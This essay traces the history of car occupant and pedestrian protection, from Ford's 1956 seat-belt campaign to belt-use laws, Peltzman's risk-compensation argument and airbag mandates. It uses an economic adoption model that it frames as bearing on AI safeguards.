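# Occupant and pedestrian protection in automobile history, and what it suggests about AI safeguards

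## Whom a safety feature protects and who pays for it

Some car safety equipment, such as seat belts, protects the people inside, and some, such as softer hoods, protects pedestrians. When the front of a car hits a pedestrian, the person's head often lands on the hood, and a hood that can crumple into empty space does less harm than a stiff one just above the engine. McQuistion and Flanders (2025), in *Review of Literature Addressing Vehicle Pedestrian Safety Market Trends*, collect reports of carmakers raising their hoods and making them easier to deform for this reason. Some cars also have an active hood, which pops up near the windshield in a collision to make more room.

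A car's buyer pays for both its seat belts and a hood designed to reduce injury to pedestrians. The belt may save the buyer's life, but the hood almost certainly won't, since people rarely get hit by their own cars. Seat belts are a form of occupant protection, meaning vehicle design that reduces injury to people inside the car, while the hood is a form of pedestrian protection, which reduces injury to people on foot whom the car hits.

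The history of the car seems to fit this pattern. Carmakers learned to advertise seat belts, airbags and crash ratings, while protection for pedestrians and for people breathing exhaust came mostly through law. That contrast would need checking against the historical record, but the reasoning behind it is economic and takes only simple arithmetic.

A pedestrian is a third party to the sale of a car, affected by the product but neither its buyer nor its seller. Harm to third parties that is not included in the product's price is an external cost. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Pigou described the general case, in which A sells a service to B and incidentally helps or hurts other people, who can't be charged for the help or compensated for the hurt. Self-interested investors then consider only their private return and ignore the effects on others. Pigou concluded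 that some specific acts of interference could make the country richer. One such act is a mandate, a legal requirement that every product of a kind must meet.

### The adoption condition

Suppose a safeguard costs the buyer *c*, and is worth *v* to the buyer and *e* to third parties. It sells unaided only if *v* > *c*, which is the adoption condition. It is worth having if *v* + *e* > *c*, because the benefit to third parties also counts. The market fails when *v* < *c* < *v* + *e*, because buyers won't pay for the safeguard even though its total benefit exceeds its cost.

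In an example with invented numbers, a softer hood adds $200 to the price of a car. The buyer values it at $20, perhaps because their children play in the driveway or because they would hate to kill somebody. Over the car's life, the hood prevents $400 worth of injuries to strangers. A buyer who chooses it is $180 worse off, so most won't. Each car sold without it loses a net benefit of $220, or $220 million over a million cars.

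If *v* rises to $250, the hood sells, and strangers get their $400 of protection for free. Brakes work roughly like this, because drivers want working brakes for their own sake and everyone in front of them benefits too. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault as its example of a failure that could hurt pedestrians and other drivers as well as the car's occupants, then applies the same reasoning to AI companies.

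*e* can also be negative. A heavy SUV protects the family inside it partly by increasing the harm to whoever is in the smaller car it hits. Saylor, in *The Road to Transportation Justice*, a law review comment on American vehicle regulation, asks why a buyer would give up that protection for the sake of a random stranger, and calls the result a classic market failure. When *e* is negative, the failure is reversed, and a design can pass the buyer's test while doing more harm than good overall.

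Informing buyers does not help much in such cases. Shill, in *Regulating the Pedestrian Safety Crisis*, notes that carmakers do not disclose to buyers the danger large vehicles pose to pedestrians, but argues that buyers would lack the incentive to act on this information even if they had it. In the invented example, a buyer who knew the $400 figure exactly would still be $180 worse off with the hood.

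Buyers are also pedestrians, however. If every car had the softer hood, the average person would gain more as a pedestrian than they lost as a buyer. The same person can therefore consistently refuse the hood at the dealer's and vote for a law requiring it. This makes surveys hard to interpret. *Cost-Benefit Analyses of Passive Restraints*, a chapter in a 1982 background paper from the US Office of Technology Assessment, cites a survey in which new-car buyers said they would pay an average of $12 a month more to save 6,000 lives a year nationwide, and $17 a month more to save 12,000. The chapter expresses doubt that such answers would carry over into the showroom. The figures are also a reason for doubt, because doubling the number of lives saved raised the average offer by only about 40%, which looks more like approval of a good cause than a price buyers would pay.

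### What competition does over time

The adoption condition describes a single purchase. Competition repeats the choice with every model year, and small disadvantages add up.

Take two designs that differ only in the safeguard. In each round of competition, let sales of the safer design grow by a factor of 1 + *s* relative to sales of its rival. When *v* < *c*, the safer car offers its buyer a slightly worse deal and *s* is negative. The odds of the safer design, meaning its market share divided by its rival's share, then follow a simple rule:

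odds after *n* rounds = starting odds × (1 + *s*)ⁿ

If *s* is −0.05, another invented number, and each design starts with half the market, the odds start at 1 and fall to 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, after ten rounds. The safer design's share is then 0.60 / 1.60, or about 37%. After fifty rounds it is about 7%. If *s* were +0.05, the safer design's share would rise to about 62% in ten rounds.

This rule does not include *e*, the benefit to strangers, so a hood that saved ten times as many pedestrians would lose ground just as fast. This can happen even when carmakers care about pedestrians. Askell and colleagues point out that people inside companies do care how their products affect others, and that treating firms as pure profit-seekers is a deliberate worst case. A carmaker that cares about pedestrians can absorb part of *c*, which brings *s* closer to zero, but it pays for this out of profits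 that its rival keeps.

The rule exaggerates in one respect, because it treats *s* as fixed when real buyers differ. Some have a *v* well above $200 and will keep buying the hood after everyone else has stopped. The safer design is therefore more likely to shrink to a niche or survive as an optional extra than to vanish.

A mandate on all sellers removes the disadvantage. If every car must have the softer hood, every carmaker bears roughly the same cost, no one can win customers by leaving it off, and *s* between them is zero. Buyers still pay for the hood, and in the invented example each is $180 worse off as a buyer. The mandate rests on the judgment that $400 of benefit to strangers justifies that loss. It also has to cover everything that buyers would accept as a substitute, because a rule for sedans that exempts pickups leaves a cheaper rival in the market. A voluntary commitment, which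 is a public promise by firms that no law enforces, is weaker still, since any firm that quietly drops the safeguard gets the 5% advantage back.

A tax is an alternative to a mandate. Econlib's *Arthur Cecil Pigou* notes that Pigou favored taxing activities that harm others. A $400 tax on every car without the softer hood would make buying the $200 hood cheaper than going without it, and the buyer would then compare *v* + *e* with *c* without having to think about strangers. Either remedy requires the government to estimate *e*, and a mandate based on a bad estimate can force people to buy protection worth less than it costs.

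### Why buyers undervalue their own protection

So far *v* has meant the buyer's true benefit. But buyers act on their own estimate of that benefit, which can be much too low even when nobody else's safety is at stake. Seat belts are the standard example. *Auto Safety Regulation* (Arnould and Grabowski, 1981) reported that fewer than 20% of occupants used them, despite good evidence that they prevented deaths. The belts were already in the cars by then, so occupants only had to take the trouble to fasten them.

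Part of the explanation is that people do not ask for safety equipment they have never heard of. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (1980), which American insurers fund, found in a market study that price and fuel economy dominated car buyers' priorities, but that safety became a concern once buyers learned what features they could have.

The risk on any one trip also looks tiny to the driver. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used American travel and accident statistics to put the chance of a fatal accident at about one in 3.5 million person-trips, and the chance of a disabling injury at one in 100,000. Buckling up takes a little effort every time and almost never makes a difference, while each safe trip without a belt strengthens the habit of not wearing one. Yet over fifty years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the same odds add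 up to roughly a 1% chance of a fatal accident and a one-in-three chance of at least one disabling injury.

People discount rare losses even when they can see the figures. Slovic and colleagues describe a farm-management game in which players could pay $500 to insure against each of several hazards, all with an expected loss of about $495. Seventy-three percent of players insured against a one-in-four chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a one-in-500 chance of losing $247,500, enough to lose them the farm.

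The same psychologists then tried to change how people saw the risk of driving by giving some volunteers the odds for a single trip and others the odds for a lifetime. About 10% of the single-trip group thought the information would change their use of belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear belts more. Support for mandatory protection was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group. This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak, because there were only 79 participants, mostly students, and they reported intentions, not behavior. Each set of odds also came with a statement that belts were unnecessary or quite important, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the advice. Slovic and colleagues doubted that the change would last through many more uneventful trips, and thought that strictly enforced belt laws or automatic devices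 such as airbags might be the only way to protect most motorists.

Optimism further lowers drivers' estimates of their own risk. Slovic and colleagues cite findings from several countries that 75% to 90% of drivers consider themselves better than average, and Saylor cites a 2018 American survey in which 73% did. Someone who thinks accidents happen to worse drivers will not pay much for protection against them.

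Discomfort is harder to classify, because it is a real drawback and not a mistake. *Cost-Benefit Analyses of Passive Restraints* describes a dispute about whether going without a belt could be a sensible choice. The economists Thaler and Rosen put the yearly benefit of wearing a lap belt at about $10 and argued that the time spent buckling and unbuckling could easily be worth more. Arnould and Grabowski put the benefit of a lap and shoulder belt at $38 to $78 a year, in 1975 dollars, and concluded that people were failing to take small probabilities seriously. The chapter replies that Arnould and Grabowski dismissed discomfort too quickly, which seems right. For someone who drives 300 hours a year, the whole benefit disappears if avoiding the discomfort is worth 13 to 26 cents an hour. Some of the people who left their belts off had probably judged their own interests correctly, and a more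 comfortable belt would have helped them more than being told to wear one.

A safeguard can fail to sell because buyers misjudge its value to them or because it mostly benefits other people. Information, crash ratings and better design can help when buyers misjudge, but they do much less for a feature like a softer hood, which mainly protects pedestrians.

### Two versions of the historical claim

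People who contrast seat belts with hoods designed to protect pedestrians may be making a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that occupant protection needed no law because buyers wanted it and carmakers supplied it. The weak claim is that carmakers became able to sell occupant protection, whatever first prompted it, but not pedestrian protection.

The best support for the strong claim comes from airbags. The economists Mannering and Winston (1995) found that carmakers offered them because consumers were willing to pay for them, and that this willingness grew as news of real crashes spread through the media and friends. In an Australian survey, Roy Morgan Research Centre's *Willingness to pay for vehicle safety features*, over 80% of new-car buyers were willing to pay at least the estimated retail price for a package of occupant protection. Both findings suggest that *v* exceeded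 *c* for many buyers by the time anyone measured it.

Buyers preferred airbags to automatic belts, but that does not show the law was unnecessary, because the law already required one or the other. The Mercatus Center (1998), a research center generally skeptical of regulation, describes the sequence in the United States. A federal standard required seat belts in passenger cars from January 1968. In 1984 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, required restraints that work without any action by the occupant. Carmakers first met that rule with automatic shoulder belts, which buyers found awkward, and within a few years they were switching to airbags. Before these rules, the industry had a saying that safety doesn't sell, which a Transportation Systems Center study tested against Ford's 1956 safety campaign.

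American law has not been limited to protecting third parties either. Saylor describes a 2003 Senate hearing on two dangers of SUVs and pickups, each responsible for roughly 2,000 deaths a year. Rollovers mainly threaten the vehicle's own occupants, so a careful buyer had reason to look for electronic stability control, which helps prevent them. Crash incompatibility, the mismatch when a tall, heavy vehicle hits a lower and lighter one, mainly threatens people in the other car. Under the adoption condition, incompatibility had the stronger case for a mandate. But Congress ordered a rule on rollovers, and NHTSA required stability control on all new vehicles by 2011, while accepting voluntary standards from carmakers on incompatibility.

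The weak claim fits this evidence better, but it also needs qualifying. In GfK's *Europeans agree in the future we'll pay more for safer cars* (2015), 43% of respondents said they would pay more for innovations that improve passenger safety, and 38% said the same of features that reduce the risk to other road users. That five-point gap is much smaller than the weak claim would suggest. However, people who say in a survey that they would pay more may not do so, and some features that protect other road users, such as automatic brakes, also protect the driver.

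Carmakers' advertising is better evidence, because they pay for it. Among press releases from the six brands that sold best in Europe in 2022, McQuistion and Flanders found 112 that mentioned pedestrian safety features. Automatic braking for pedestrians was the most common, with 43 mentions, but 26 releases mentioned the design of the hood or body and 10 mentioned active hoods, which do nothing for the person who buys the car. The releases also contained 33 mentions of an award or of a good score from Euro NCAP, the European program that crash-tests new cars and publishes the results. So European carmakers did find something to sell in pedestrian protection, though it may have been either the safety of strangers or the score.

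## Seat belts, from optional extra to legal requirement

The American car industry's maxim that "safety doesn't sell" rests largely on one case. In the fall of 1955, Ford launched its 1956 cars with a safety campaign called Lifeguard Design, then dropped the safety theme within months. In *Seat Belts*, the Transportation Systems Center's study of the campaign, Ronan (1979) reexamined the sales figures and concluded that the industry had drawn the wrong lesson.

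Seat belts came to cars from airplanes. Researchers at Cornell University who had studied plane crashes turned to car crashes in the early 1950s, using detailed reports from highway patrolmen and doctors. They estimated that 20% of crash victims were injured by being thrown from the car, and that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of a significant injury. Many drivers, however, believed that being thrown clear of the wreck would save them.

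Doctors pressed for seat belts before car buyers did. The American Medical Association asked carmakers in June 1954 to consider putting belts in all cars, and the American College of Surgeons made a similar request in February 1955. By the end of 1955, a delegate to the medical association was calling for federal standards, and legislators had introduced belt bills in the US Senate and several states.

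The only commercial precedent was discouraging. Nash, a smaller carmaker, had put belts in about 40,000 cars in 1949, and a year later it found that people had used only 1,000 of them. But this was not a fair test. According to Curbside Classic, a car-history website, the belts came with Nash's reclining front seats, and its sales literature did not promote them.

### Ford's Lifeguard campaign

Every 1956 Ford had three Lifeguard features as standard. The door latches resisted springing open in a crash, the rearview mirror had a plastic backing to hold broken glass, and the hub of the steering wheel sat six inches below the rim, so the wheel would give way slowly under the driver's chest. Padding for the instrument panel and sun visors was a $16 option. Seat belts were also optional. They cost about $9 a seat, and Ford dealers charged $12 to install a pair, so belts for the two front seats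 came to about $30.

Ford had good evidence that belts worked. It had compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 similar cars without them, in similar accidents, and found about 60% less injury with belts. But making belts standard looked risky, Ronan explains. A belt cost the manufacturer about $5, so putting five in each of 1.5 million cars would have cost $37.5 million, for a device that most customers had never used. A rival that left belts out would have had a $25 cost advantage on every car.

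General Motors (GM), which sold about half of all new cars in the United States, opposed belts. It refused to help fund the Cornell research, to which Ford and Chrysler gave $600,000 between 1955 and 1957. GM's safety engineer, Howard Gandelot, chaired a committee on belts for the carmakers' trade association. The committee reported that engineers could not ethically recommend belts until somebody established whether they protected or injured people in major collisions. Its evidence of harm included an experiment in which researchers strapped drugged dogs into a cage with window-washers' belts across their stomachs and dropped the cage. Ford and Chrysler rejected the report, and the association never released it.

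GM also believed that any talk of crashes made driving seem less fun and so hurt business. This worry made some commercial sense even if belts worked perfectly. If Ford's advertisements won some buyers from Chevrolet, GM's best-selling brand, but frightened others out of buying a car at all, Ford could sell more cars while the industry sold fewer. GM, with half the market, would bear about half of that loss.

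Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, pushed the campaign through despite similar fears among his colleagues. He argued that the government would step in if carmakers did not act on safety themselves. Ford raised its advertising budget by 30%, to about $21.8 million, and set aside a third of it for safety. Ford sent dealers brochures that compared crashed Fords with crashed Chevrolets, and a crane lifted a car by its seat belt on live television.

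The brochure for the belts was much gentler. According to Curbside Classic, it advertised peace of mind, less sliding across the bench seat in turns, and belts in five colors that wouldn't wrinkle clothes. It contained little about injury, which suggests that even Ford was unsure how bluntly it could sell protection.

Competitors responded quickly. GM had said it did not plan to provide belts, but by late fall it had decided to offer them as an option too.

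Chevrolet then began to pull ahead in sales. In late January 1956 Ford's top management told its public relations department to play down safety in favor of performance and styling, and by late summer the advertisements did not mention safety at all. Ford executives attributed the change to falling sales. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose account Ronan repeats, wrote that GM executives had privately pressed their former colleagues at Ford to stop. Both explanations could be true. Ford kept the equipment, however. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, traces the Lifeguard features through at least the 1959 models.

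### Whether safety sold

Ford's factory sales of cars fell by 25.5% in 1956, slightly less than the industry's 26.6%. Ford's share of new-car registrations rose slightly, from 27.6% to 28.4%, while GM's stayed at 50.8%. Ford was also at a disadvantage that year because Chevrolet had restyled its cars and Ford had barely changed its own. These figures make it hard to argue that the safety campaign drove customers away.

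It is also hard to argue that Ford's 1956 safety campaign attracted many buyers. The Henry Ford's museum record *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* states that selling safety did not increase car sales, and Mac's Motor City Garage concludes that Ford neither gained nor lost against Chevrolet because most buyers ignored the message. Some Ford Division officials thought the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than they expected, but they were judging their own work. Ford's market share rose again in 1957, to 30.4%, after the company returned to advertising styling and performance, but market share depends on too many other things to show whether the safety campaign helped or hurt sales.

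Orders for the optional equipment are better evidence, because each one was a buyer's decision to pay for safety. In November 1956 Ford announced that one in seven buyers had ordered belts. Ronan also gives a figure of 11.2%, or about one in nine. Either number was high for a new option. Only 4% of Ford buyers had ordered power steering in its first year and 6% had ordered tinted glass, although 25% had ordered an automatic transmission. Many more buyers ordered dashboard padding than belts, at 45%.

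Demand for belts also exceeded Ford's expectations. McNamara told a House subcommittee that suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month suddenly received orders for 1,000 a day, and that Ford could not keep its dealers stocked. Some buyers who wanted belts may have gone without them because of the shortage, so the share who wanted belts may have been higher than 11.2%.

Ronan estimates that 5% to 7% of all buyers of 1956 cars ordered seat belts. If the figure was 5%, Ford Division customers placed about half of the belt orders, and only about 3% of other buyers ordered belts. Ford's advertising probably explains part of the gap, though people who already cared about safety may also have chosen Fords.

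Ronan was right that belts sold well for a novelty, but at least six in seven buyers declined them, so belts failed the adoption condition for most people.

Some of these refusals were reasonable, given the quality of the belts on sale. Consumers Union, which tests products for buyers, bought 39 brands of separately sold belts in early 1956, and two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards. Buckles broke and stitching tore. The failures included belts that GM's Chevrolet and Pontiac brands offered as options. Every brand also stained cloth to some degree. Buyers couldn't tell a strong belt from a weak one by looking, and there was no official standard for car belts. The trade association, still under GM's influence, had helped block one proposed standard as premature.

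Ronan's estimate that Ford's retreat led to 200,000 unnecessary deaths over ten years is too high. He took Ford's estimate that belts in every vehicle could save 20,000 lives a year and multiplied it by ten. To save that many lives, the campaign would have had to put belts in every car, old and new, almost at once, and persuade everyone to wear them. Neither Ford's sales nor what happened after belts became compulsory makes this plausible.

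### Requiring belts in cars

Ford sold lap belts, while the three-point belt, which also restrains the chest, is usually credited to Volvo. The Swedish carmaker let rivals use its patent freely and made safety central to its advertising. An open patent makes a safeguard cheaper for competitors to offer but does not increase their customers' demand for it.

*A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) mentions that states were the first to require seat belts. Congress passed an auto safety act in 1966, and the federal belt standard for passenger cars followed in 1968. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* lists other equipment that became compulsory in the same period, including energy-absorbing steering columns, padded instrument panels and penetration-resistant windshields. Ford was already selling cruder versions of several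 of these in 1956.

The mandate removed the cost disadvantage Ford had faced, but it did not get people to fasten their belts. Federal regulators then required an ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled up. Drivers objected strongly, and Congress soon ended the requirement.

The different reactions make sense, because a person could accept paying for a belt and still resent having to wear it. Buyers paid for the belt once, as a small part of the price of a car, and could then ignore it. With the interlock, they had to put up with the effort and discomfort of wearing it on every trip.

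### Requiring people to wear them

Several European countries and Australia adopted belt-use laws in the 1970s. New York was the first American state to do so, in December 1984, and nearly every other state followed within about a decade. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) compiles belt-use rates for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997, mostly from counts by observers at intersections.

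On average, use in a state was 31% before its law and 48% immediately afterward. The averages hide large differences:

| State | Before the law | Immediately after |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 16% | 52% |
| Hawaii | 33% | 73% |
| Kansas | 10% | 24% |
| Idaho | 24% | 27% |
| South Dakota | 40% | 40% |

Much of the variation came from enforcement. Under primary enforcement, police can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Under secondary enforcement, they can fine a driver for it only after stopping them for something else. After allowing for other differences between states and years, Cohen and Einav found that primary enforcement raised belt use by about 22 percentage points and secondary enforcement by about 11. The size of the fine made no detectable difference.

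Four states, Massachusetts, Nebraska, North Dakota and Oregon, passed a seat belt law, repealed it and passed it again within two years. Belt use dropped sharply after each repeal and rose again as soon as the law returned. This is a useful natural experiment because drivers in those states had already tried wearing belts and heard the arguments for them, yet many stopped once the law did not require it.

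The journalist Christopher Jensen reports that, over the longer run, national use rose from about 15% before the state laws to more than 88%. His starting figure is lower than Cohen and Einav's 31% partly because many states passed their laws late, when use there had already climbed. In Delaware, for example, use was 54% before the law took effect in 1992. So some of the rise happened without a local law, through publicity or changing habits.

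The laws also saved lives. Cohen and Einav estimated that each extra percentage point of belt use nationwide prevented about 136 deaths a year. They estimated that raising use from 68%, the level in the late 1990s, to the federal target of 90% would have saved between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year. The federal government's estimate was 5,536.

*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced the earlier results and extended the data to 2019. It found that primary laws reduced deaths among people in vehicles by 5% to 9%, while secondary laws had a smaller effect that depended on the statistical method. By January 2022, 34 states and the District of Columbia had primary laws, 15 states had secondary ones, and New Hampshire still did not require adults to wear belts.

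Opponents of these laws argued mainly from individual rights. They said that driving without a belt, unlike speeding, endangers nobody else. If that is true, belt laws only protect people from their own choices, and the case for them depends on whether those choices are mistakes.

### Peltzman's argument about pedestrians

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that compulsory safety equipment in cars made other people less safe. He reasoned that drivers value safety but also value speed and thrills, which he grouped together as "driving intensity." If crashes become less dangerous to drivers, they will drive faster. Pedestrians then face faster cars without any extra protection. This change in drivers' behavior is called risk compensation, or often the Peltzman effect.

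LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, a chapter in an economics textbook, turns the argument into a simple model. Let *x* be the driver's risk, *y* driving intensity and *S* the quality of the safety equipment. The driver can have more intensity by accepting more risk, and better equipment improves the exchange:

*y* = *S* × *x*

The driver likes intensity (*y*) and dislikes risk (*x*), and in the simplest version tries to make (1 − *x*) × *y* as large as possible. Substituting *y* = *S* × *x* gives *S* × *x* × (1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 0.5 whatever the value of *S*. If *S* doubles from 1 to 2, intensity doubles from 0.5 to 1 and the driver's risk does not change. An engineer who assumed people would drive as before would expect the risk to halve, from 0.5 to 0.25.

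However, the offset is complete only because of the model's formula. Drivers who respond to incentives but have other preferences would take part of the benefit as speed and keep the rest as safety. The model can show that risk compensation is possible, but its size has to be measured from data.

Peltzman used the past relationship between highway deaths and economic and other conditions to estimate what the death rate would have been without the federal rules, then compared this estimate with the actual rate. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20% higher without the required equipment, but Peltzman found almost no net benefit. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes him as saying that this was the result he could put forward most confidently. His evidence on pedestrians was weaker. Trends over time suggested that the rules had saved some people in cars but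 harmed pedestrians, while his cross-section data, which compare different cases at one time, did not.

*Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* reconstructed Peltzman's equations for trends over time and found them too unstable for prediction, although his argument depended on predicting how many people would have died without regulation. Robertson (1981), in *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, used records of 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes and estimated that federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths from 1975 to 1978. He also found that regulated vehicles had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and bicyclists, whereas Peltzman's theory predicts more.

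Another problem with treating Peltzman's result as a finding about seat belts is that he studied a package of equipment when most people left their belts unfastened. Drivers have little reason to feel safer because of a belt they aren't wearing. If they were taking more risks, they must have been responding mostly to equipment such as padding and steering columns, which protect occupants automatically.

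### Testing the argument with belt-use laws

Belt-use laws allowed a more direct test, because they quickly changed how many people wore belts. If belted drivers take more risks, deaths among people outside cars should rise with belt use.

A simple comparison seems to show this, but probably only because people buckle up more where driving is dangerous. In Cohen and Einav's data, a 1% increase in belt use went with 0.16% more deaths per mile traveled among people outside cars. It also went with 0.11% more deaths among people inside them, which would mean, if belts were the cause, that they kill their wearers.

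Cohen and Einav dealt with this in two steps. First they compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences such as weather and roads. Then they looked only at the changes in belt use that the laws produced. They argued that the timing of a law depended mostly on politics, so those changes were unlikely to be a response to more dangerous driving. They estimated that a 1% increase in belt use reduced deaths inside cars by about 0.13%. The estimated reduction for people outside cars was 0.04%, too small to distinguish from zero.

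An effect too small to distinguish from zero could still include some risk compensation. The usual margin of error around the second estimate runs up to an increase of about 0.2%. Even then, belt laws would save far more people than they killed. There were roughly 35,000 deaths a year inside cars and 5,000 outside them, so a 10% increase in belt use would prevent about 465 deaths inside cars and, at the upper end of that range, cause about 100 outside.

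One of Cohen and Einav's results was consistent with Peltzman's argument. When they related deaths directly to the laws, one version of the calculation showed about 8% more deaths outside cars in states that had started with primary enforcement. The result disappeared in another version, and they did not explain it. Anderson and colleagues found that it also lost statistical significance with data through 2019. Most of their other estimates for people outside cars showed no clear effect, but when they gave populous states more weight, several showed an increase in deaths after states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. A small effect on pedestrians therefore remains possible, but a complete offset does not fit the evidence on belts.

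Peltzman later gave up defending the details of his research. In Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called it "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed in the same research today to redo it. He still held that people change their behavior in response to safety rules, and said the remaining disagreement was about how much they do so in particular cases.

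### What belts imply for the two claims

Most buyers did not order seat belts, even when Ford advertised them. It took one mandate to put belts in every car and another to get most people to wear them, although wearers themselves got most of the benefit. Seat belts are therefore a counterexample to the strong claim that occupant protection needed no law because buyers wanted it.

The evidence better supports the weak claim, that carmakers became able to sell occupant protection. Ford found many willing buyers in a few months, and GM felt enough pressure to offer belts too. Every Lifeguard feature was also for people inside the car, as one would expect if carmakers thought only occupant protection might sell. But Ford stopped advertising safety before anyone could learn how far demand would grow, so 1956 shows that a market for belts existed, but not that it would have reached most drivers.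 Padding outsold belts by at least three to one, which suggests that buyers were more willing to pay for protection that required no effort from them.

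## Airbags, from regulatory fight to selling point

An airbag protects people without requiring them to do anything. When a sensor detects the sudden slowdown of a crash, a chemical charge fills a folded bag with gas. According to Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags*, a driver's bag inflates in 30 milliseconds. The driver's body then pushes the gas out through vents over the next 45 milliseconds, which softens the impact with the inside of the car.

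Federal regulators took up airbags in the late 1960s because so few people fastened their seat belts. They wanted passive restraints, which need no action by the occupant. The main alternative to the airbag was the automatic belt, which stays attached to the door and crosses the occupant's body when they get in. Most people in the debate saw airbags as a substitute for ordinary belts, although an airbag works best when the occupant also wears a belt.

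### GM's optional airbags

In 1970 GM told regulators that it would put airbags in all its cars by 1975. *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, another chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1982 paper, describes how GM scaled back this plan. In 1973 GM cut its production target for 1974 and 1975 from 1 million cars with airbags to 150,000. It built about 10,000, all large cars, over three model years and then stopped, citing a lack of demand.

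GM had some evidence for this. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of airbag regulation, describes a telephone survey of 475 people who had bought full-size 1975 Oldsmobiles. Sixty-eight percent had been somewhat aware of the airbag option, 11% had considered it and 3% had bought it. More than half thought airbags would be beneficial if all cars had them, but only 1% had a great deal of interest in buying one at $300, compared with about a third at $100. But GM said it was already losing $250 on each system, so it could hardly afford to charge $100.

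This was a poor test of demand, much like Nash's seat belts in 1949. The oil crisis had just caused a collapse in sales of large cars, and GM officials later acknowledged that the company had failed to promote the option. Still, airbag makers concluded that buyers didn't want airbags and stopped production work. One of them, Allied Chemical, said it did not expect to make airbags in significant numbers without a federal mandate.

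### A rule made, withdrawn and restored

That mandate took about 60 official notices. The Department of Transportation proposed requiring passive restraints in 1969, and in 1972 it required them for the front seats of all new cars by August 1975. After the public's hostile reaction to the ignition interlock, Secretary of Transportation William Coleman suspended the requirement in 1976 and proposed a trial with up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, canceled the trial and issued a new rule in 1977 that would have covered all cars by the 1984 model year. The Reagan administration withdrew that rule in 1981.

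In 1977, NHTSA had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the rest. By 1981, carmakers planned to use automatic belts in about 99%, and most of these belts would be easy to detach and leave detached. NHTSA had not changed its mind about airbags, but it concluded that the rule might cost $1 billion and achieve very little.

State Farm, a car insurer with an interest in fewer injuries, challenged the withdrawal in court. In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co.* (1983), Justice White wrote for the Supreme Court that an agency needs a reasoned explanation for withdrawing a rule, just as it does for making one. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to give one, because it never considered requiring airbags alone. If detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA could have stopped accepting them and still required airbags. The carmakers'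 lawyers argued against an airbag mandate, citing problems such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars, but the Court would not accept reasons that the agency had not given.

The justices split five to four on whether NHTSA had also dismissed automatic belts too quickly. The majority thought the agency had overlooked inertia, since people must fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. Many people wore belts only some of the time, so an automatic belt might well protect them more often. The four dissenters thought NHTSA could reasonably doubt that the increase in use would be worth the cost. The Court sent the matter back to the agency without ordering airbags.

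In July 1984 Secretary of Transportation Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule that phased in automatic restraints, starting with the 1987 models and covering all cars by the 1990 models. But the requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed belt-use laws that met federal criteria.

Critics called this the trapdoor. Carmakers lobbied for belt-use laws that would end the rule. Insurers and safety groups also wanted belt-use laws, but they lobbied for ones that failed at least one of the criteria and so wouldn't count. New Jersey's maximum fine, for example, was $20, below the federal minimum of $25. California's law would lapse if the department ever counted it toward the total. As a result, many states passed belt-use laws and the rule on automatic restraints survived.

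Dole's rule favored airbags without requiring them. During the phase-in, a car that protected its driver automatically with something other than a belt counted as one and a half cars toward a manufacturer's quota. Ford then asked to combine a driver airbag with an ordinary passenger belt, because it had not solved the problems of passenger airbags. In 1987 the department agreed to accept this combination until September 1993.

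### Chrysler's conversion

Ford's first attempt to sell airbags in ordinary cars went about as badly as GM's. Ford offered them on the Tempo and the Mercury Topaz for more than $800, and by February 1987 it had sold 749 cars with them. That May it temporarily cut the price from $815 to $295. Mercedes-Benz, whose customers had more money, sold its airbags without much trouble.

Lee Iacocca fought airbags in the 1970s as president of Ford, and he repeated his objections in a best-selling autobiography. In May 1988, as head of Chrysler, he announced that the company would make driver airbags standard. Chrysler ran full-page newspaper advertisements with the line "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?" Ford announced standard airbags for one of its luxury cars the following month. By the 1990 model year, 27% of new cars had a driver airbag.

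In March 1990 two Chrysler LeBarons with airbags collided head-on in Culpeper, Virginia. Both drivers walked away, though only one was wearing a seat belt, and Chrysler built a television campaign around the crash. Helen Petrauskas, a Ford executive, thought news stories of this kind increased demand more than any company's marketing.

Mannering and Winston, who also credited such news, concluded that the market for airbags had worked efficiently, and that this cast doubt on the value of safety regulation. People knew what airbags were well before most of them were willing to pay for one. In a federal survey in early 1986, before most of these stories, more than 90% of people had heard of airbags, but only a third said they would pay as much for one as for a car stereo with a cassette player.

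Car prices can also be used to estimate what buyers would pay. In *The Price of Safety*, Boulding and Purohit (1996) estimated a hedonic price equation, which divides a car's price into amounts for its separate features. In their model, a safety feature is worth the reduction in the buyer's chance of dying multiplied by the value of avoiding death. They found that buyers' behavior was consistent with the model for both airbags and antilock brakes.

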